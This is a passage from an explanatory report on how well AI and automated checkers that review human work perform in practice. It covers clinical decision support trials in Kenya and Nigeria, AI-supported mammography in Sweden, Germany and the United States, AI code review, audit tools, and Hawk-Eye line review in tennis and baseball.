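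The comparison makes clinicians look as though they favoured bad advice over good, which isn't quite fair. When the researchers reviewed the replies with the most serious safety concerns again, they found that most of the problems were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician can follow that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually means changing the plan. The 58% may therefore be a poor measure of clinicians' judgement. It does point to a weakness in the checker, which is given the clinician's diagnosis and treatment before it responds and sometimes agrees with a mistake.

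### Why better records may not mean healthier patients

The trial's panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with AI as without it. These improvements are too large to be due to chance, but patients did not clearly benefit.

Part of the answer is that treatment rarely fails in primary care, whatever the clinician does, because most coughs and fevers get better on their own. In the earlier study, physicians found treatment errors in more than half of visits, while only about 2% of the trial's patients had a treatment failure within two weeks. Even if errors caused all of those failures, fewer than one error in 25 would lead to a failure.

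Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which was very optimistic. If failures had instead fallen by 13%, as treatment errors did, the trial would have needed roughly 130,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, on its own planning assumptions. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000. The trial therefore makes a large short-term benefit unlikely but provides little evidence about a small one. Two weeks is also too short to see the benefit of, say, treating high blood pressure.

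Ignored advice would further reduce any benefit, but it can't alone explain the gap between notes and outcomes, because the notes improved despite it. A third explanation is that the notes improved more than the care did. The panel didn't know which clinicians had used AI Consult, but the tool had helped to shape the notes the panel read, and clinicians could copy its suggestions into the record. A physician who reads a full history and a well-reasoned plan will tend to rate the visit highly, whether or not the patient's treatment changed.

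Some of the trial's other results fit this explanation. Among adults, 4.7% received a new diagnosis of high blood pressure with AI and 5.5% without. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with AI and 79% without, and the share who got the right treatment was no higher with AI. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the antibiotic comparison involved only 315 patients. Still, if care had improved as much as the ratings suggest, one would expect a clear change in at least some of these measures. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

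*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study in Nigeria, tested the problem with raters more directly. Community health workers at two clinics examined patients and drafted a care plan for each, then revised it after reading a language model's feedback. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, so the AI never affected anyone's care. The physician later rated both plans without being told which was which, drawing on their own examination of the patient and not only on the notes.

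The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and after 95% of visits they said the AI had helped them give better care. But the physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, but tests of little use rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

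For 59 patients, academic doctors who had never met the patient also rated the plans from the written notes. The table compares the two groups' ratings for those patients.

| Who rated the plans | Original plans with an error | Change after AI feedback |
|---|---:|---:|
| Academic doctors reading the notes | 63% | 16 points lower |
| Physicians who had examined the patient | 93% | 4 points lower (could be chance) |

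One would expect this if AI feedback improves a plan on paper more than it improves the plan for the patient. But the academic doctors may have been right. They had more training, and much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI tended to recommend more care. The academics may have judged the long-term risk better, or the physicians may have known better what these patients would keep up. The researchers had also picked the 59 patients because the physicians' ratings were extreme, so these patients are not typical.

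Laboratory tests provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if nobody had ordered them. In their original plans, the health workers failed to order a blood test for about 45 of the patients with anaemia. After the AI's feedback, they still missed about 44, although they ordered the test for 14.5% of patients instead of 9.1%. The extra tests went almost entirely to people without anaemia. The physicians failed to order the test for just as many patients with anaemia.

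The health workers weren't good at filtering the model's recommendations either. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and these were about as likely to move the plan's tests and prescriptions away from the physician's choices as towards them. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought them closer to the physician's choices. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its feedback improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap. A checker that works from someone's notes is limited by what that person noticed, and apparently by other factors too.

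These results don't carry over directly to Kenya, because Penda's clinicians have broader clinical training and the company spent months adjusting its tool. A physician's plan is also an imperfect reference standard. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat higher ratings of notes as proof of better care, and to have people who have seen the patient do at least some of the ratings.

### AI in Swedish breast screening

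Breast screening trials can measure a more informative outcome, cancers that emerge between screening rounds, because these cancers are serious and national records can capture them. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading by two radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

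In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 before any radiologist read it. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 or more, the software's marks on suspicious areas.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
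| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, which also reports that the AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings. This implies only about one woman in nine had her mammogram read by two radiologists. Nearly all the others had just one human reading because of their AI score.

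The main result is non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20%. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), and the upper end of the interval is just below the limit of 1.20. The trial therefore shows that radiologists could do far less reading without a large increase in interval cancers, but not that AI reduces these cancers, because the confidence interval also includes increases of up to 18%.

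The radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez goes further in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), calling the 12% reduction clinically relevant. It would be if it were real, but a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. The types of interval cancer are a more encouraging sign. The AI group had fewer invasive ones (75 against 89) and fewer that had grown large or spread into nearby tissue (38 against 48), though Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as a description.

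The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but some of it may not benefit patients. In the AI group, sensitivity was 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so it seems that most of the additional cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives if they would have become dangerous later. Others might never have harmed the woman, and finding those leads to unnecessary treatment. Settling this would take longer follow-up that tracks deaths from breast cancer.

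Miranda Gómez also notes that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. The trial is still much stronger evidence than the archive simulations, because the radiologists were using the AI to make real decisions. If the AI's marks led them to overlook some unmarked cancers, as in the reader experiments, the harm did not outweigh the benefits.

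The main limitation for second reading is that the AI never checked a judgement a radiologist had already made, so the trial can't provide a rescue rate. It also can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of having two people read the riskiest mammograms.

### Trials closer to a true second reading

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI read it independently. This let the researchers compare several ways of combining the same readings. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9% more. The AI alone found 2% fewer, which was also within the study's limit for non-inferiority.

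*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the study also tested the AI as a third reader. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the case went to the radiologists' consensus meeting even if neither of the two readers had flagged it. This is very close to a second reading in the strict sense, since the AI could add a suspicion but couldn't remove one. This arrangement outperformed ordinary double reading. Unlike in the archive simulations, real people decided whether to act on a flag that only the AI had raised, and the woman's care depended on their decision.

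ScreenTrustCAD wasn't randomised. Every woman had all three readings, and any of them could lead to her recall, so the study can't compare interval cancers between methods. It also can't show how radiologists would behave if AI permanently replaced a colleague. The Korean AI-STREAM study took place in a programme where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. It found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without, with no significant change in recalls. It wasn't randomised either, and it tested the AI as an aid to the radiologist.

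The Kenyan trial is therefore unusual in combining random assignment, real patients and an AI that responds to what a clinician has already written. In a similar trial of breast screening, one radiologist would finish reading the mammogram, and then either the AI or a second radiologist, chosen at random, would check the result. To compare interval cancers as precisely as MASAI, the trial would need about as many women and at least two years of follow-up.

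## Checkers in daily use in clinics, software teams, audit and tennis

Trials follow people for a few months or years, but a checker in routine use may stay in place for decades. American breast screening has the longest record of such use. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to consider.

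### Computer-aided detection in American breast screening

Computer-aided detection (CAD) had done well in tests on selected mammograms, many of them showing cancer. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. By 2016 more than 92% of American imaging facilities had it, according to Medical Xpress (2022). The payments helped CAD spread. In AuntMinnie's *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, the statistician Donald Berry adds that manufacturers built it into digital mammography equipment and that radiologists found its marks comforting.

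Two large observational studies compared mammography screening with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). The first followed 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002, during which seven of them adopted CAD. The second used digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, and compared 495,818 that radiologists read with CAD to 129,807 that they read without it.

| | Seven facilities before CAD | Same facilities with CAD | Later study, without CAD | Later study, with CAD |
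|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

With CAD, radiologists at the seven facilities recalled more healthy women, and the biopsy rate rose by a fifth. The small gain in sensitivity could easily be chance, because only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer. The early harm may also have faded. NEJM Clinician summarises an analysis of 1.6 million mammograms up to 2006, in which specificity at facilities that adopted CAD fell by only half a percentage point and sensitivity didn't change.

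Matthew Gromet, who ran breast imaging at a large practice in Charlotte, reviewed 231,221 mammograms and found better sensitivity with CAD and only a small rise in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*. But the later study in the table, which covered 66 facilities and 271 radiologists, found no benefit on any measure of accuracy.

Its most worrying result concerns 107 radiologists who sometimes read with CAD and sometimes without. They found 89.6% of cancers without it and 83.3% with it. Comparing each radiologist's readings with and without CAD removes differences in skill between radiologists, but not differences between the mammograms. If radiologists tended to use CAD for difficult images, it would look worse than it was. The researchers advise caution about this result.

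The early tests were misleading, and *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* attributes much of this to false marks, which averaged one to two per case. At that rate, if the software marks 90% of cancers, 18 to 31% of its marks are right in a test set where half the women have cancer. In a clinic where five women in 1,000 have cancer, fewer than 0.5% are right, so radiologists have good reason to stop taking the marks seriously.

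### How much has changed with newer AI

Newer software can raise far fewer false alarms. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women in the German programme, where two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI came from the Berlin company Vara, one of the authors' employers. Its "safety net" was a second reader in the strict sense because the radiologist read the mammogram first. If the radiologist cleared a mammogram that the AI rated highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could keep or change the decision.

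| Stage | Mammograms |
|---|---:|
| AI group | 260,739 |
| AI rated highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Alert shown to a radiologist | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, a far better rate than for CAD's marks. This is partly because the threshold was strict, and radiologists saw an alert on fewer than 1% of mammograms. The study includes cancers found at screening but not interval cancers, so we can't tell how many cancers the AI failed to flag, or how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists didn't accept were right. The other radiologist may also have spotted some of the 204 cancers, so not all of them would necessarily have been missed without the AI.

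The comparison with ordinary reading is harder to interpret. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI, so the two groups differed from the start.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment accounts for which radiologists read each mammogram and how the AI had rated it. It more than doubles the apparent gain in cancer detection, from 8% to 17.6%, and turns a clear increase in recalls into a slight decrease. Some adjustment was necessary because the AI had rated more of the mammograms in its own group as normal. But when an adjustment changes an estimate this much, the result depends heavily on whether the researchers adjusted for everything that mattered. They tested for remaining bias by estimating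 the effect of a placebo intervention, which came out at 0.8%, with a confidence interval from about −10% to +12%. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a bias of several percentage points.

In the adjusted figures, about 0.6 of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. The later CAD study had also found more of these (1.2 per 1,000 with CAD and 0.9 without) but no more invasive cancers. As with the additional cancers in the MASAI trial, finding them may not help every woman.

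The German software also tagged more than half of the mammograms as "normal" before anyone had read them, so in this role it was not a second reader. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms tagged normal. In the other group, where radiologists couldn't see the tag, they found 25 among 107,164. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36. The gap of 16 may be partly due to chance or differences between the radiologists, but a gap like this would also be expected if radiologists search less carefully when the AI has already called an image normal. It is much smaller than the 204 cancers found after radiologists accepted the software's alerts.

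American results are mixed. AuntMinnie reports that Ambinder and colleagues compared 21,630 mammograms read before one practice introduced an AI tool with 24,520 read afterward, and found no significant change in recalls or cancers detected. At around five cancers per 1,000 women, each group would contain little more than 100 cancers, so even a real 20% increase in detection would usually not be statistically significant. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the AI's effect from the effects of other changes between 2022 and 2025, such as in staff or patients.

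The much larger ASSURE study compared 208,891 scans read with an AI workflow to 370,692 read without it. The cardiologist Eric Topol reports that the workflow increased cancer detection by 21.6%. But The ASCO Post explains that the workflow could also send suspicious scans to a second breast imaging expert. The 21.6% therefore includes the effect of an additional human reader.

Radiologists who use these tools seem less impressed than those who don't. In a 2026 survey described in AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*, 59.3% of non-users expected AI to reduce recalls, while 34.7% of users reported that it had. The radiologists may not have checked these impressions against their own recall rates.

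### What it means when a developer acts on a comment

Software companies usually judge an AI reviewer by how often developers act on its comments. *Automated Code Review In Practice (2024)* describes a company that adopted a reviewer based on Qodo's open-source PR Agent. Developers marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved, and the study concludes that the tool improved bug detection and awareness of code quality.

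A resolved comment can be about a variable name or lead to a needless change, so the 73.8% is less impressive than the same share would be for a checker in a hospital. Suppose 100 of the 738 resolved comments in every 1,000 concern real bugs, and automated tests or a human reviewer would have caught 60 of those anyway. The AI would then have prevented 40 bugs. These bug counts are invented, but a company that knows only the 73.8% can't rule them out. A tool could also raise the share by commenting only on the most obvious problems.

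Figures from different companies may describe different activities. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk (2026)* cites a Google study in which developers used machine-suggested edits to address 7.5% of all code review comments. The AI was helping developers respond to reviewers' comments, so the 7.5% doesn't measure how good an AI reviewer's own comments are.

A company could measure prevented defects by switching the AI reviewer on for a random half of its code changes and counting the bugs that surface later in each half. This would take months and many changes, since most changes contain no serious bug. But the difference between the two counts would reflect only the bugs that the tool caught and nothing else would have, minus any that developers introduced while acting on bad comments.

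A team may reasonably accept more missed bugs for fewer comments. In the test by Yang and colleagues described earlier, the AI's top-ranked comment caught 36.2% of the bugs that had escaped human review, and its top three caught 55.4%. Suppose one change in 100 contains such a bug and the AI comments at the same rate on clean changes.

| Comments read on each of 1,000 changes | Comments read in total | Bugs caught, out of 10 |
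|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 5.5 |

Reading the first comment on each change catches one bug per 276 comments. Reading the second and third comments catches one more bug per 1,040 comments or so. At 30 seconds a comment, that is nearly nine hours of reading for each additional bug. This is probably acceptable to a team that makes medical devices but not to one that can fix its website in minutes. The nine-hour estimate also depends on developers reading the third comment as carefully as the first.

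### Audit firms count users, not errors caught

In June 2025 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published guidance on AI. Its announcement (FRC, 2025) said AI tools were moving beyond experimentation in some audits. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025), published the same month, covers how the six largest firms approve and monitor their automated tools. Some of these tools use machine learning to look for unusual entries, as described earlier. At the time of the review, the firms used generative AI only for things like chatbots that assist staff.

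None of the six firms formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. When firms monitored a tool, they mainly counted how many audit teams used it, typically to manage software licences. One firm set usage targets for certain tools, but a firm can meet such a target with a tool that finds nothing or flags large numbers of harmless exceptions.

All six firms did test tools before release, for example by comparing a tool's output with the expected output. This can show that a tool applies its rules correctly, but not that the rules catch the misstatements auditors overlook. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations on its approval form, though others put them in training material. Most reapproved a tool only when it changed, and one required reapproval at least every three years. Waiting until the tool changes could be a problem if it learns what is normal, because a client's business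 can change while the software stays the same.

The FRC encouraged firms to develop measures of the tools' effect on audit quality and to update their AI approval procedures soon. Its findings use information that firms supplied in the second quarter of 2024, so practice may have improved since then. The FRC has since issued guidance on generative AI and AI agents, which ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* describes as the first from any audit regulator.

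Quality is harder to measure in audit than in breast screening. A cancer registry can report a tumour two years after a screening, but nobody reports misstatements to audit firms in this way, and many never come to light. A firm could start modestly, by counting how many corrections to the accounts began with a flag from the software and having a second team examine a random sample of the entries the software didn't flag.

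### Tennis umpires under Hawk-Eye

Tennis shows much more clearly how people respond to a checker, because cameras record where every ball lands. In 2006, professional tournaments began to let players challenge line calls. When a player does, Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 mm, shows on a big screen where the ball landed, and the call is upheld or overturned in front of the crowd. Umpires make their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's result, so the system works as a second reader.

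*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compared 109 men's tennis matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played after. Hawk-Eye recorded the ball in both groups, so the researchers could identify wrong calls that nobody challenged. The table covers balls that landed within 100 mm of a line.

| Wrong calls per 100 | Before review | Under review, first call | Under review, after challenges |
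|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Called in, landed out | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Called out, landed in | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Total | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

Hawk-Eye can judge almost any ball correctly, but it corrected only about 28% of wrong calls. It rules only on calls that a player challenges, and players don't challenge most of the wrong ones.

Umpires also became more willing to call close balls in. The rate of wrong "in" calls on balls that landed out by less than 20 mm rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, while the rate of wrong "out" calls on balls that landed in by less than 20 mm fell by 4.1 points. Overall accuracy on balls within 100 mm of the line improved by 1.1 points after adjustment, but that could be chance. On serves within 20 mm of the line, the error rate clearly rose, by 7.3 points from about 32%.

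#### Why umpires called more balls in

*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the study attributed the shift to the psychological cost of being overruled. Almog and colleagues now put more weight on what happens after the reversal. If an umpire calls a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the point is normally over. A wrong "out" call stops play, so when Hawk-Eye reverses it, the chair umpire has to decide whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and then award the point or replay it. The players may dispute that decision too.

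The challenge figures support this second explanation. Players got 33.8% of wrong "in" calls overturned but only 21.6% of wrong "out" calls, so an umpire who only wanted to avoid being overruled would have had a reason to call more balls out, but umpires called fewer out. Within a match, they also reacted more strongly after Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call than after it reversed an "in" call. Embarrassment may still matter if wrongly stopping a rally is the more embarrassing mistake.

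The main weakness is that Hawk-Eye review was not randomly assigned. The matches without it came almost entirely from earlier tournaments, and the data don't identify the umpires. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments that appear in both groups, the difference between the results for balls just outside the line and just inside it shrank from 14.5 to 10.2 points, and could be due to chance. Television viewers could also see Hawk-Eye replays before the challenge system was introduced, so even the earlier umpires faced some public scrutiny.

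An organisation can mispredict a checker's effect if it assumes that people will keep making the same decisions. If umpires had kept making the same calls as before, the same rates of correction would have left 10.2 errors per 100 close calls instead of 9.0. The change in their calls therefore made review look better on a simple count of errors, but it would have made review worth less than predicted if a wrong "in" call did more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call. In medicine, one kind of error often does much more harm than the other. A radiologist whose software flags only missed findings, never false alarms, may start to recall more women.

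#### A similar system in baseball

Major League Baseball began letting players challenge ball and strike calls in 2026. Lee and colleagues analysed 4.1 million pitches thrown since 2015 and the 8,447 challenges made in 2026 up to late August. Of those challenges, 53.6% succeeded. Umpires' strike zone moved towards the automated one by more than the earlier trend would predict. After a challenge overturned a call, umpires temporarily adjusted their calls near that edge of the zone, but the change didn't consistently last into the next game.

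Baseball introduced a new definition of the strike zone in the same season. Lee and colleagues allowed for this by measuring every season against one fixed zone, but umpires may still have changed their calls because of the new definition rather than because players could challenge them. The new definition does not as easily explain the brief adjustments umpires made after individual calls were reversed.

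### Do people lose skill or care?

Tennis umpires show little sign of taking less care because a machine will catch their mistakes. If they had stopped concentrating, they would probably have made more errors on easier calls too, but their error rate fell by 1.7 percentage points on serves that landed 20 to 100 mm from a line. The extra errors on the closest serves look more like a side effect of calling doubtful balls in. In baseball, umpires' consistency in applying their strike zone mostly followed its earlier trend, although one season is too short to reveal a slow loss of skill.

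In both sports, people are corrected in public, which gives them a strong reason to stay careful. A yellow box on a clinician's screen is private, but the Kenyan clinicians described earlier still triggered fewer red alerts over time. If they had left the thinking to the software, one would expect red alerts to have increased.

Evidence from mammography is less comforting, but most of it comes from software that radiologists could consult while reading. The 107 radiologists in the CAD study used the software for most of their mammograms (a median of 93%), yet did better without it. This suggests that they relied on the marks in the moment, not that they had lost skill. The study doesn't show whether they finished their own reading before looking at the marks. The German "normal" tags appeared before the reading began, so the lower detection rate there, if it is real, is also a result of showing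 the AI's opinion too early. Neither result is good evidence about AI whose opinion is shown only after the radiologist has finished reading.

A clinic could check whether its staff are losing skill by occasionally switching the checker off and comparing their accuracy with what it was before the checker was introduced. It could also save every first judgement and track how often the checker disagrees. If German radiologists began to leave suspicious areas for the safety net to catch, the number of alerts per 1,000 mammograms would rise. A software update or a change in the patients could also raise that number, so the clinic would also need to test its radiologists each year on the same kind of cases, without the AI.
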